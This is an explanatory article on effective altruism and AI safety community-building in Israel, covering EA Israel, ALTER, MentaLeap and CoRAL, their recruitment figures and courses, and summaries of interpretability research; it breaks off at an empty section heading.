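# Effective altruism and AI safety community-building in Israel

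## What are these groups, and how did they begin?

Several small organisations in Israel try to interest students, engineers and academics in effective altruism and in the safety of advanced AI. The oldest is EA Israel, a national group that volunteers started in 2018. The others are ALTER, a research and policy nonprofit; MentaLeap, a group that studies the inner workings of neural networks; and CoRAL, a very small group of mathematical researchers. They have shared members, a board member and sometimes a workspace. Most public information about them comes from their own reports.

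### Effective altruism, AI safety and community-building

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Rona Tobolsky, a community manager at EA Israel, has described it in more practical terms, as teaching people how to choose the social action that helps others most. According to the Daily Herald, an American newspaper, a group led by the philosopher William MacAskill and others coined the term in 2011 and founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA now funds and supports local groups in many countries.

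Effective altruists usually compare problems before they compare charities or careers. They ask how many people or animals a problem harms and how badly, whether extra work on it would help, and how few others already work on it. Their answers differ. For its 2027 conference, EA Israel planned sessions on AI safety, biosecurity, global health and development, animal welfare, and conflict between great powers.

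AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make these systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a system on a measurable target and then use it in situations the training never covered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Learning Theory* that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. The cause may be a reward that fails to capture what the developers wanted, a user who looks for the worst possible prompt, or a lapse in human oversight.

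Many effective altruists prioritize AI safety because of an argument about expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. AI systems may come to outperform people at most tasks. If nobody can reliably direct them, they could harm everyone alive and, in the worst case, end the prospects of all later generations. Even a modest probability of harm on that scale means a large expected loss. Far fewer people work on preventing this harm than on building more capable systems, so one more researcher might make a noticeable difference.

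The argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether work done now makes it less likely. Field trials cannot settle either question. Effective altruists who doubt that the catastrophe is likely, or that current work reduces the risk, have reason to prefer causes where results are easier to measure. Opinion varies among the Israeli organisers too. Edo Arad, who co-founded EA Israel and has sat on the boards of both EA Israel and ALTER, gives his own donations to animal welfare.

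Community-building means finding, teaching and connecting people so that more of them work on a cause. An organiser may achieve more by persuading two engineers to change careers than by changing their own career. EA Israel (2023), in its review of the previous year, wrote that a larger EA community matters only as a means to a better world. By that standard, attendance at meetings counts for little unless some attendees later do useful work that they would not otherwise have done.

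### From a café table to a registered nonprofit

The first signs of an organised community in Tel Aviv come from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, where people discussed the dangers of advanced AI long before most universities took an interest. In April 2012 a reader posted *Meetup : Tel Aviv, Israel* (2012), inviting others to a branch of the Aroma café chain. The city had no regular meetups at the time, and the organiser had never attended one, but promised to sit at a table with a LessWrong sign for two hours even if nobody came.

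Regular meetings began in about 2013, often in Google's Tel Aviv offices. *Less Wrong Israel Meetup* (2015), a notice for an April game night, describes a group that met every second Tuesday and alternated talks with games. The advertised topics of conversation were physics, how to save the world effectively, and "friendly AI", an early name for AI alignment. Over time the meetings became almost weekly. They also drew on effective altruism and on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with the same readers, and a separate EA group started to meet in the same building.

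Sella Nevo and Arad founded EA Israel in 2018. Nevo led Google's flood forecasting project and taught applied ethics and information security at Tel Aviv University. Arad had a background in mathematics and computer science. Gidon "Gidi" Kadosh became the group's first chief executive. Asaf Ifergan, Nadav Brandes and Shay Ben Moshe were also involved by 2020, when they commented on the group's plans.

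EA Israel and the LessWrong meetup shared a building and some interests, and they sometimes worked together, but it would go too far to call EA Israel an offshoot of the meetup. *Asaf Ifergan's Shortform* advertised a joint talk on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. The talk assumed no knowledge of AI. The speaker was Vanessa Kosoy, who would later lead CoRAL. She was then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on alignment theory.

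For some time the organisers did not know whether EA Israel would last more than a few months. Almost nobody in Israel had heard of effective altruism, and most of the volunteers had demanding jobs. The organisers first concentrated on building a community and left charitable projects to other organisations. Newcomers complained that the group was "only talking". The organisers attributed this to an Israeli preference for *tachles*, a colloquial word for getting down to business, and began to offer volunteers practical projects. But in 2020 one organiser guessed that the group still spent about 80% of its time on community-building and outreach and 20% on its own projects.

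A grant from CEA then let Kadosh work part-time as EA Israel's first paid organiser, which gave the group some capacity to plan for the first time. EA Israel became a registered Israeli nonprofit in the third quarter of 2020. It explained in a 2021 progress report that registration would let it accept donations for its projects. It also hoped that Israelis would eventually be able to deduct donations to effective charities abroad from their taxes, but it obtained the status for this only towards the end of 2022.

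Yuval Shapira became the first community manager. The staff grew from two part-time employees at the start of 2022 to seven people by the end of the year. Turnover was high that year, and some volunteer-run projects ended with the change to a paid staff. Kadosh left in October to run VIVID, a start-up that makes self-improvement tools.

In its early plans, EA Israel tried to avoid giving the impression that effective altruism was only about AI risk. When it advertised an event on AI safety, it aimed to present the subject as one cause among several. People who wanted to focus entirely on AI therefore had a reason to form their own groups.

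### How the four groups relate

EA Israel remains the general entry point. It teaches newcomers the basic ideas through courses and student groups, advises people on careers, and helps members start projects.

David Manheim began setting up ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, in 2021. In *ALTER Israel*, Manheim (2022) announced that the organisation had launched with funding. Its purpose was to build an academic and policy focus in Israel on preventing catastrophic and existential risks. By the end of 2022, ALTER had run an AI safety conference in Israel and planned to keep building a community of people working on AI safety there.

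ALTER's focus has since shifted from recruiting Israeli academics to AI policy and standards, which it now names as its main concern (ALTER, 2026). Much of this work takes place in international committees. One draft standard, on human oversight of AI systems, is close to completion, and ALTER has pressed for wording that makes clear that oversight takes more than a person nominally "in the loop". ALTER still supports a prize for AI safety research done in Israel.

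MentaLeap appeared in 2022. Its founder, Itay Yona, formerly worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The group focuses on interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs by examining its internal parts. These computations emerge in training, so even the people who build a model often cannot explain how it reaches an answer. EA Israel's review described MentaLeap as a reading and hackathon group for EA Israel members who wanted to reduce AI risk. Yona's 2025 funding appeal, *Sustaining and Scaling a Grassroots Research Collective for Neural Network Interpretability*, instead describes a collective of more than 500 AI researchers, neuroscientists and cybersecurity experts, and does not present it as a branch of effective altruism.

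CoRAL stands for Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy names two team members, herself and Alex Appel, and describes their aim as a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. Researchers could use such a theory to analyse how an unaligned AI might become a threat, and to prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions. Unlike the other three groups, CoRAL exists to do research, and it recruits only when it needs another researcher.

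Kosoy's team used to work within ALTER. ALTER (2025) announced that the team had become a separate organisation, but a year later ALTER was still handling some of the team's administration, and Kosoy's salary still came through it. Kosoy lists herself as both research lead at CoRAL and director of AI research at ALTER. She is also a doctoral student at the Technion, a university in Haifa, and writes that her doctoral research is the same as her work for the two organisations.

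EA Israel has no authority over any of these groups, but as a registered nonprofit with an office and paid staff, it could offer practical help. In 2022 it gave ALTER organisational support. In 2023 ALTER reported that the two were hosting weekly coworking sessions for people working on AI safety.

With so much overlap, the same achievement can appear in more than one annual report. EA Israel's review of 2022 lists Kosoy's research among the Israeli EA community's accomplishments, and ALTER reported on work with her in the same period. Both organisations also report a campaign, run by people from ALTER, to add iodine to Israeli salt. EA Israel says that it is describing the work of community members as well as its staff, but adding up the organisations' claims will still count some of the work twice.

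In 2021 EA Israel wrote that it had supported the foundation of Probably Good, a career-advice organisation with an international audience. Nevo, who also co-founded Probably Good, said that it received no money or other resources from the group but would probably not exist without EA Israel. Both statements can be true, because much of what a community contributes is personal contacts and encouragement, which rarely appear in financial records.

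### The country they work in

Israel has about ten million people, and most of them live within a two-hour drive of one another, so a single national group can hold events that people from most cities can reach. EA Israel's organisers have also found that, because the country is small, volunteers often know someone in a technology company or in politics.

The army drafts most Jewish citizens and Druze men at about eighteen. Arab citizens are generally exempt, and most ultra-Orthodox men have in practice not served. Men serve for roughly two and a half to three years and women for about two. Most conscripts serve before university, so Israeli students commonly begin a degree at 21 or later. They tend to be more focused on their careers than first-year students elsewhere, which leaves them less time for student societies.

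Technology companies make up an unusually large share of Israel's economy. In recent years the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, has estimated that high tech accounts for between a sixth and a fifth of national output, about half of exports or more, and over a tenth of jobs. The industry is the obvious alternative employer for engineers who might move into AI safety.

Israel's academic computer science research is concentrated in a few institutions, mainly the Technion, the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. EA Israel helped students start groups at the last two in 2022. Israeli AI researchers also work in industry and abroad. A survey of them by CTech, an Israeli business news site, includes people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, some of them in Boston and San Francisco. CTech also reports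 that Israel played little part in developing AI models until recently, but that several new Israeli laboratories have begun to do so.

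## How does EA Israel bring people in, and how many stay?

Newcomers usually meet EA Israel at a public event or online. Its page on an international forum for effective altruists links to an events calendar, a WhatsApp group, a newsletter, a website, a Facebook page and a Slack workspace. About half of the respondents to EA Israel's 2021 survey had first heard of effective altruism through the organization.

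EA Israel's website has a form where visitors can ask to learn more, volunteer or get career advice. An organiser then calls those who want to join the community, to help them settle in and find something they can contribute. In the staff's experience, giving newcomers a suitable task is one of the best ways to get them involved. After the call, a newcomer might join a discussion group, take a course, volunteer on a project or talk to a career adviser. Some do several of these, in no fixed order.

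EA Israel reaches the most people through public events, which also require the least commitment. By spring 2021 it had held about 21, including a lecture by Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics. Regular audiences had grown to between 50 and 100 people when the pandemic stopped the increase. In 2022 the group held around 20 more events, with about 500 participants in total, or some 25 per event. The staff doubted that a single event has much effect unless it leads to something else. For 2023 they planned fewer one-off events and wanted to use the larger ones to launch projects or new groups.

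### The four circles of 2020, and why people dropped out

In September 2020 EA Israel sorted the people around it into four circles, according to how much they took part:

- The **board** had seven members, who met monthly and made the group's decisions.
- The **contributors** were about 18 others who worked actively for EA Israel or for the international movement. They had one working meeting and one social meeting a month.
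- The **participants** were about 22 people who belonged to a reading group or similar activity, or had recently asked to volunteer.
- The **followers** were everyone further out, including about 900 people on Facebook and 350 newsletter subscribers.

An organiser from EA Philippines pointed out that these circles recorded how involved people were in EA Israel, not how well they understood effective altruism or whether it had changed their careers or donations. One of the Israeli organisers largely agreed. In practice the circles weren't based only on involvement, because they also included some people who worked professionally on an important problem but rarely attended events. EA Israel wanted at least a quarter of its contributors to know the movement's ideas very well, but had not yet found a way to test this.

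Three to six people a month were asking to become more involved. Most never followed through, either with the activity they had asked about or with learning more. This wasted the time of the few experienced members who could mentor them, so the organisers put less effort into publicity and more into keeping the people who had already come forward. The organisers thought newcomers dropped out for three reasons.

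Some people did not find the ideas appealing and probably never would. The organisers decided to spend their time on others.

A second group had the wrong impression of the ideas or the community, and might think, for instance, that it was only for people in quantitative professions. A first-time visitor would probably spend a couple of minutes on the website, so the organisers worked on first impressions. They explained only the core ideas and chose vivid colours over a plain academic style. They also tried to reach people the community lacked, for example through a network of women in high tech. The community still had too few women two years later, and EA Israel planned some women-only events for 2023.

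Other newcomers wanted to take part but found it hard to commit to anything new. For them, the organisers relied on activities where the same people met regularly and one experienced member could look after several newcomers at once. The organisers also wrote instructions and checklists for volunteer tasks so that people could see what they were agreeing to.

These explanations were the organisers' own judgement, and the cases can be hard to tell apart, because someone who says they are too busy may simply be unconvinced. The organisers also noticed that, across all three groups, many Israelis readily accepted the idea of doing good effectively, but most struggled with the idea that a stranger abroad matters as much as a fellow citizen. EA Israel addressed this in its Hebrew donation guide by explaining why the best opportunities to help people are likely to be in poor countries.

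### Courses, short and long

Kadosh presented a fuller theory of recruitment at an EA conference in London in 2022. As EA Israel summarised it, newcomers can see how much effort a long course will take before they can see what they would gain from it. The group therefore tried to act like a service provider. It asked what people already wanted, such as help with a career decision or a way to judge whether a project works, and offered that in several formats. People could then try a single discussion or a short course to find out whether a longer course was worth their time.

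EA Israel's short courses, called crash courses, have four or five meetings and are mainly for young professionals. In 2022 the group ran nine of them, with 59 graduates in total. It didn't report how many people started, so the dropout rate is unknown. Matan Levine, a student of medicine and research, taught one of the courses to six people at the Technion. As far as he knew, it was the community's first activity there.

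An advanced version for existing members taught methods for comparing projects. Participants practised cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how much good a given amount of money does. They learned to write a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how a project is supposed to produce its result, and to score options against several weighted criteria.

The introductory fellowship, an unpaid discussion course with set readings, takes much longer. EA Israel started it with ten students, who met weekly, after taking advice from the EA group at Harvard and others. In the same period, it had five monthly reading groups with 34 active members in total.

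By 2022 new student groups at Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University were running their own year-long fellowships. Fellows studied theory in the first semester and set up a project in the second. Together the groups had 25 fellows, who were launching about ten projects. The groups also reached over 120 other students through workshops, events and meetings. Each group had two student organisers and ran its own events. EA Israel gave them weekly advice by phone, helped with social media and handled their grant money. It had hesitated to set up such groups in 2020, partly because student societies are less common in Israel than in many other countries.

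A course for academic credit can reach students who would never apply for a fellowship. Community members created one in practical ethics at Tel Aviv University, and 40 students enrolled in its first semester. EA Israel says it became the university's top-rated course. Enrolling in the course is weaker evidence of interest in effective altruism than enrolling in a fellowship, since students also need the credits.

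In 2022 members were developing a version for a much larger audience. This was probably *Making a Difference*, the Tel Aviv University online course that Nevo now teaches with Dan Lahav, who runs a company that secures advanced technology. The course has nine lessons in two parts. The first part covers global health, global development and animal welfare, where evidence about what works is fairly good. The second covers climate change, pandemics, AI and other risks, where the stakes are higher and the evidence is weaker, and ends with a lesson on careers. The course is in English and anyone can enrol for free, so many of its students may never meet anyone from EA Israel.

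### From courses to careers

Volunteers gave EA Israel's career advice at first. By 2021 the group had advised dozens of people on careers or thesis topics and held two careers events with over 250 participants in total. In 2022 it matched promising applicants with members who had relevant experience and a little training as advisers. Members could also submit a CV through a form and hear about suitable jobs.

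The group encouraged members to attend the movement's international conferences, and 48 did that year. There were also three retreats, one organised by volunteers. Sixty people attended the last, in November, for which EA Israel reported a net promoter score of 8.5. Net promoter scores run from −100 to 100, so 8.5 was more likely the average rating on a ten-point scale, which would be a good result.

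The student group at Tel Aviv University ran a career programme in the winter of 2022–23 for students who planned to work in mental health. *Mental Health Career Program* (Shwartz, 2023) describes five weekly two-hour meetings. Noam Shwartz, who managed the programme, hired a professional facilitator to lead it with Arad. The published figures are unusually complete: 21 people applied, 14 reached the interview stage, 10 started and 6 finished.

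Shwartz counted herself among the participants, so nine other people started and five finished. The other four left within five weeks, even though they had filled in an application form and been interviewed. Shwartz thought the homework was probably too heavy, and that the organisers should have checked more carefully whether applicants had time for the whole course. The departures also hurt the remaining group. The programme cost about $5,300, mostly for the facilitator, and took about 130 hours of other organisers' time.

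At first impression, people who finished seemed motivated to keep thinking about their careers in light of effective altruism. Shwartz wanted half of the participants to have taken the first steps of a high-impact career plan within a year, and intended to survey them then.

Career programmes have since become central to EA Israel's work. Its undated job advertisement, *Co Director*, sought someone to help lead the group for at least 60% of full-time hours, design career programmes and "influence impactful career decisions at scale". In a 2026 funding application, EA Israel divided its work into a career track and a community track. The career track consists of a fellowship, individual advice, a job board and help for new projects.

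The application also mentions the PACE Fellowship and the Impactful Career Program. EA Israel planned to invite people from its next national conference to apply for PACE, and two newcomers had joined the Impactful Career Program after a workshop at the January 2026 conference. The application does not include either programme's length, curriculum or total enrolment, so they cannot be compared with the 2022 courses.

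### Why newcomers get practical work

EA Israel started practical projects in response to the complaint that it was "only talking", but its organisers came to value them mainly as a way to recruit people. A project might suit someone who would rather build a website or learn about policy than spend their free time in a discussion group. Volunteers could pick up the ideas of effective altruism as they worked. EA Israel says the organisers were open about this, telling volunteers that its most important projects required a good knowledge of effective altruism and that it was best to start with something simpler.

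This policy had drawbacks. A project that is good for recruitment may do little direct good, and the organisers accepted that newcomers would at first do less valuable work. Many projects could help only people in Israel, a small country. The projects also needed managers when management time was already scarce. In 2020 the organisers listed spreading themselves over too many activities among their greatest risks.

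Maximum Impact, a programme launched in 2022 to evaluate Israeli charities, is the clearest example of the approach. EA Israel intended it to make Israeli philanthropy more effective and to strengthen the community through practical work. It attracted 15 to 20 active volunteers, and ten academic researchers joined the community through it. The programme published 21 cost-effectiveness analyses, and its judges identified three charities as relatively cost-effective. It needed two paid staff members, and very little of the work concerned AI.

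### How large is the community?

EA Israel has published several counts of its members, but it changed the categories each time.

| | September 2020 | Spring 2021 | End of 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active people | 25 (board and contributors) | about 35 active volunteers | about 80 volunteers | no count given |
| Other measure of membership | about 22 participants | about 131 in regular activities | 100 "highly engaged" people | no count given |
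| Online following | about 900 on Facebook; 350 newsletter subscribers | about 1,300 on Facebook; 450 newsletter subscribers | about 2,500 across all platforms | no count given |
| Paid staff | one part-time organiser | a paid chief executive | seven people | 2.3 full-time posts |

The numbers in a row are therefore only loosely comparable. The change from 131 to 100 in 2022, for example, doesn't show that membership fell, because "highly engaged" is a stricter description than "in regular activities". The volunteers and the highly engaged people may also overlap, so adding 80 to 100 could count many of them twice. The online totals surely include people who follow the group on more than one platform.

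Some of the early figures are also inconsistent. In 2021 EA Israel reported 450 monthly website visitors, which it said was 300 more than in the third quarter of 2020. That implies about 150 visitors then, but its own count from September 2020 was about 650. The newsletter figures have a similar problem. The counts of active volunteers are more consistent, and the number clearly grew. EA Israel wrote that the community doubled during 2022.

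None of this shows how many newcomers stay, though a very rough estimate is possible for the first period. EA Israel gained about 12 active volunteers between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2021. If three to six people a month were still asking to get involved, about 27 to 54 would have asked in those nine months, or two to five for each volunteer gained. Some volunteers will have left and others will have arrived by different routes, so this is not a true retention rate, which would require following the same people from year to year. EA Israel planned to improve its records and set up an evaluation system in 2023.

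Some people also stay in the community without changing much in their lives. Most respondents to EA Israel's 2021 survey had already adjusted their career choices to some degree, and most felt positive about making further changes but had not yet done so.

### What happened when the group hired staff

Having paid staff allowed EA Israel to run more programmes but also unsettled the volunteers. By the end of 2022, it had fewer highly involved volunteers relative to its membership than before. A monthly online discussion called "Talking Effectiveness" got good reviews but ended because of that year's staff turnover. EA Israel responded to the turnover by looking for new employees who were likely to stay.

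For 2023, EA Israel hoped to have student groups at five universities, 100 crash course graduates and 150 highly involved members. By the end of the year, it also wanted the equivalent of four full-time employees for the community and two for its work on donations.

By 2026, EA Israel's staff had shrunk to 2.3 full-time posts, well under half of what the group had planned for. This figure can't be compared directly with the seven people on staff in 2022, because some of them worked part-time. One large event can now take up much of the group's capacity. The January 2026 conference, for example, occupied about one full-time post for four months.

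### One cause among several

EA Israel's organisers tried to balance the topics they covered, keeping AI risk as one among several. They worried that if the latest Facebook posts and the next event were all about a single cause, a visitor might conclude that the whole community focused on it.

This approach suits a country where few people know the movement. People who care about animals or global poverty can join without first accepting an argument about future AI, and those who doubt that argument have a reason to stay. Newcomers may also become interested in AI later, after learning how to compare problems.

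But a general introduction leaves little time for AI. Only one of the nine lessons in *Making a Difference* is mainly about AI risk, though another introduces it alongside other possible catastrophes. The AI lesson has to cover what AI is, its present and future dangers, and existing work on safety and security. That may be enough to interest an engineer, but it cannot prepare anyone for research. People who already want to work on AI safety may also have little patience for weeks of material on other causes.

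EA Israel has partly solved this problem by offering separate activities for people with particular interests. By 2022 a member was running an AI safety reading group, and the office hosted a co-working day for people interested in the field. The organisation later set up a more specialised course, Heron. Its undated advertisement, *Program Manager, Heron Program for AI Cybersecurity*, describes a selective programme for security experts that meets one evening a week for 10 to 12 weeks. EA Israel could keep its general introduction broad while Heron recruited people specifically to work on AI.

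EA Israel's reports do not break down staff time by cause, so the share now spent on AI safety is uncertain. It is probably a minority, since most of the advice, courses and events serve people interested in any cause. However, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave EA Israel $139,228 for a pilot programme in information security, apparently Heron, and classed the grant as work on risks from advanced AI. The grant equals more than half of the group's current annual budget of about $220,000.

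In its 2026 application, EA Israel singled out AI safety and biosecurity as fields where Israelis' career choices could matter most. The new fellowship it was then preparing with the local branch of a student biotechnology organisation was in biosecurity. EA Israel also described what several people had done after the January conference, and none of the examples was about AI safety.

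## What do the AI safety reading groups do?

Since 2022, people who come to EA Israel already interested in AI have had their own group in MentaLeap, Itay Yona's interpretability group. Its members read papers, enter online hackathons and sometimes publish research. There is more public information about MentaLeap than about any other AI safety reading group in Israel, though much of it comes from Yona himself.

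### What interpretability researchers look for

In *How AI language models 'think'*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, a researcher explains interpretability using the example of a user who asks a language model who the country's first prime minister was. The model is a mathematical function that turns the text of the question into the text of an answer. It has trillions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. An interpretability researcher wants to know which parameters store the fact and how the model gets from the question to the name.

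This matters because a model can reach a right answer in more than one way. It might link the country to the office and the office to a person, or it might produce whichever name most often appears near the words "first prime minister". Both methods work for a famous case, so checking only the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. Developers face the same problem, with more at stake, when a model refuses a dangerous request and they need to know whether it would also refuse in an unfamiliar situation.

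### How MentaLeap works

MentaLeap met every two or three weeks in 2022 to discuss papers and take part in online hackathons. It had seven permanent members and more than 40 participants, drawn from information security, AI research and neuroscience. These details come from the earliest account of the group, in EA Israel's review of that year. Yona probably wrote that account, because EA Israel asked members to describe their own year.

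This mix of backgrounds suits interpretability research. Security specialists often have to work out what a program does without its source code, which is similar to studying a neural network, since nobody wrote the rules it follows. Neuroscientists have long studied brains by disabling a small area and watching what changes. Interpretability researchers do much the same to artificial neurons, but they can undo the damage and repeat the experiment.

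A hackathon gives newcomers a small research project with a deadline. One of the 25 entries in Apart Research's online *The Interpretability Hackathon* was "Probing Conceptual Knowledge on Solved Games", from a group that called itself "israel xai team" (XAI usually stands for explainable AI). A solved game is one where the result of perfect play is known, and probing means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to test whether the classifier can detect a particular concept there. From the title, the team seems to have looked for recognisable ideas inside a game-playing network, in a setting where it could check the right move. The entry may well have come from MentaLeap, but the list of entries doesn't mention MentaLeap.

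Members also learned by reproducing published work. Yovel Rom, a machine-learning researcher at a medical start-up, worked with Yona to recreate visualisations by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. The visualisations show a network's weights, the parameters that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Rom described the project as a way to try to get into AI safety research.

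The AI safety reading group that a member of EA Israel was running in 2022 was probably MentaLeap too. EA Israel's review doesn't name the group, but the group had also entered two hackathons. EA Israel left AI safety off its list of subjects in which it wanted to start new groups in 2023, presumably because it already had an AI safety group.

### From 40 participants to 500 members

According to Yona's 2025 funding appeal, a small reading group had grown in three years into a collective of more than 500 members. It had held more than 40 reading sessions.

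The appeal does not define "member" or give attendance figures, so the number of regulars among the 500 could be 20 or 100. A number that large most likely covers everyone who has joined a mailing list or chat group, which takes a few seconds and which people seldom leave. The 500 should therefore not be compared with the seven permanent members of 2022, and even the 40 participants may be a stricter count. Yona wanted part of the new money for "deepening member engagement", so he evidently thought that many members could be doing more.

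Yona counts forty sessions in three years, or about one every four weeks. At its 2022 pace, the group would have held between 52 and 78. Either it began to meet less often or Yona left out the hackathons and research meetings, which he mentions separately. The group still lasted much longer than EA Israel's "Talking Effectiveness", which ran for only half of 2022.

Three people formed the core team. Yona set the agenda and led the hackathons, Dan Barzilay ran research mentorship, and Yanir Marmor helped with logistics and partnerships. Members took online courses together and held regular research meetings, where they could get advice and technical help. The group also paid for ten participants to fly to major conferences. Its grant was due to run out at the end of August, and Yona wanted new funding to pay a part-time coordinator and set up a legal organisation.

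One member, Bary Levy, commented in support of the appeal. He wrote that he had already decided to move into AI safety when he joined about three years earlier, and that the group had helped him learn very quickly and had led to research collaborations and job opportunities.

MentaLeap outlasted the grant. In December 2025, Yona listed it as his affiliation on *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a security weakness in language models. The affiliation doesn't show how often the group was still meeting.

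### Why a model cannot keep repeating a word

Yona's appeal listed three papers by members. The first, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), investigates why a language model may drift into unrelated text when a user asks it to repeat one word many times.

Their explanation begins with attention, the process that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) as it handles the current one. Many models give the first token in a text far more attention than its meaning justifies. Researchers call this an attention sink. It seems to absorb surplus attention harmlessly, and it helps keep the output fluent.

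For this to work, the model has to detect which word came first. In LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, the first attention layer does this indirectly. Its components tend to attend to any word except the current one, but the first word has no earlier words to attend to and can't attend to later ones, so it attends to itself. This leaves a distinctive signal that causes one or two neurons slightly further on to add very large values to the word's internal representation. Later layers then attend heavily to that word.

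This method fails on a long run of the same word because the first layer barely distinguishes the later copies from a word on its own. The researchers proved that the representation of the last copy approaches that of a single word standing alone as the number of repetitions grows. The copies dilute the model's attention to the earlier text. If attention were spread evenly, a five-word instruction followed by 500 copies of a word would receive only about 1% of it. The neurons that should respond only to the first word therefore also respond to the copies, and the model's output goes wrong.

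To check that these neurons were responsible, the researchers set their output to zero. The unusually large representations shrank, both for the first word and for the repeated ones. They then wrote a short patch that holds a neuron at its normal level for every word except the first. The patch stopped the failure in the examples they published. They ran five standard benchmarks on three models with and without the patch. Of the 15 scores, 13 changed by less than one percentage point, and the largest fall was 1.8 points.

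The explanation is incomplete. Some words didn't trigger the problem in LLaMA-2, and the number of repetitions needed ranged from 450 to 4,000 across four models. The first layer's exact behaviour was specific to LLaMA-2, and the patch doesn't fully remove the underlying weakness. But the researchers traced a fault that users could see to particular neurons and repaired it with little downside. Many people hope interpretability will make the same possible for more dangerous faults.

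### What "Wales" means after "Princess of"

The second paper, *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025), examines what a single component adds to a model's representation of a name. It builds on Patchscopes, a method that uses a model to describe its own internal states. A researcher copies the model's internal state at one word and inserts it in place of X in a new prompt, such as "The meaning of X is:". The model then completes the sentence.

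This often works for the full state but almost never for the output of an MLP, a block of neurons in each layer that adds information to the state. Jacobi and Niv suspected the information was there but too faint, so they multiplied the MLP's output by a number, α, before inserting it.

They tried this on the word "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described the MLP's output as "Tesla, Car Company" without amplification and "Royalty Title of a Woman" with it. After the model added the MLP's output to the rest of the state, the description was "British Princess". For "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the description was "Chemical Compound" at an α of 3, "Rock band" at 9, and "Band from California" at 12.

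Jacobi and Niv also compared the methods on a larger set of prompts and found many more successful descriptions with amplification. However, the comparison seems to favour their method. Patchscopes is the same procedure with α fixed at 1, so their method, which tries six or more values, has more chances to produce a good description. They also set the threshold for success themselves, partly by seeing what worked. Their published examples are famous names, which make the right answer easy to recognise. It is less clear how a researcher would choose α when the right answer is unknown, which is when the method would be most useful.

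The third paper, by Amir Sarid, was still under review. Judging by its title, it was about when a reasoning model can stop working on a problem, which is mainly a question of efficiency. Yona also mentioned three more papers on central problems in AI safety that were in progress with Israeli professors.

MentaLeap's contribution to this research is hard to establish, because a reading group can introduce co-authors or improve an idea without being credited. The repeated-word paper has five authors, at Google DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley, and MentaLeap appears in neither the author list nor the acknowledgements. Yona signed it as a DeepMind employee, so he presumably had his employer's support. Jacobi and Niv signed theirs as independent researchers. The acknowledgements suggest a shared circle. Jacobi and Niv thank Yossi Gandelsman, one of Yona's co-authors, and both papers' acknowledgements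 include Guy Dar, whose earlier work was one of the starting points for *Superscopes*.

### Courses, shared workspace and universities

Rom also organised a team to take Technical AI Alignment Fundamentals, an online course, partly to strengthen the AI safety community in Israel. The AI safety co-working day at EA Israel's office served people who already had something to work on. EA Israel didn't report how many people joined either activity, or whether they continued.

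EA Israel's two student groups mainly helped students choose careers in any cause area. EA Israel hoped to add three more groups in 2023, at the Technion, Ben-Gurion University and Reichman University.

Students who want to do interpretability research can also look for a university laboratory. At the Technion, Yonatan Belinkov's team studies how language models do arithmetic. *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) describes models that use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb, rather than memorising the answers or following a general method. Only a few neurons control the calculation. A model may still make an elementary mistake, such as taking half a decade to be 2.5 years. Belinkov also warns that current methods mostly deal with simple tasks and small models. This applies to MentaLeap's repeated-word paper too, as the models it examined in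 detail had only seven or eight billion parameters.

Israeli academics also take part in interpretability work that is explicitly about safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), which reviews the state of interpretability for AI safety, has co-authors at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Bar-Ilan University. One of them, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, helped develop the Patchscopes method that Jacobi and Niv extended.

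Israel's expertise in interpretability extends beyond its community groups. MentaLeap's main advantage over a laboratory is that it is easier to join. An engineer with a full-time job can discuss a paper every few weeks without enrolling in a doctorate.

### Missing from the directory

AISafety.com's *Communities* directory lists groups that discuss or work on AI safety. As of its 30 March 2026 update, it included AI Safety Türkiye and AI Safety UAE but no group in Israel. It had well over a hundred entries, including groups in other small countries such as Croatia, Finland and Singapore.

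Israel may still have had an active group. Yona had published under MentaLeap's name less than four months earlier, and EA Israel was running conferences and career programmes. A directory like this can include only the groups its editors know about. A listing also doesn't prove that a group does much, since an entry may be anything from a staffed office to a few students without a website.

A group closing wouldn't fully explain the gap either, because the directory keeps many defunct groups, including ones in Munich and Uppsala, and labels them inactive. The scope of the Israeli groups also explains little. MentaLeap describes itself as a research collective and EA Israel covers many causes, but the directory also accepts groups with only a "partial focus on AI safety".

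The most likely explanation is that nobody had put an Israeli group forward, perhaps because the organisers find most of their members through friends, colleagues and EA Israel. The omission still matters for people outside those circles. A student in Haifa who searched the directory for others worried about AI would find groups in Turkey and the Emirates but none in Israel.

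## How has ALTER tried to interest Israeli academics in AI safety?

ALTER began with universities, whereas EA Israel starts with the general public and MentaLeap attracts engineers who want to discuss papers in their free time. When it launched in 2022, ALTER planned to introduce Israeli academics and graduate students to AI safety at a conference. It hoped to follow this with grants, further programmes and contacts abroad for those who were interested.

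A professor who takes up AI safety can bring several doctoral students into the field, and computer scientists already have much of the technical knowledge that EA Israel's newcomers lack. But academics have research plans, grants and reputations in other fields, so they give up more by changing direction than a student does.

### Two days in Haifa

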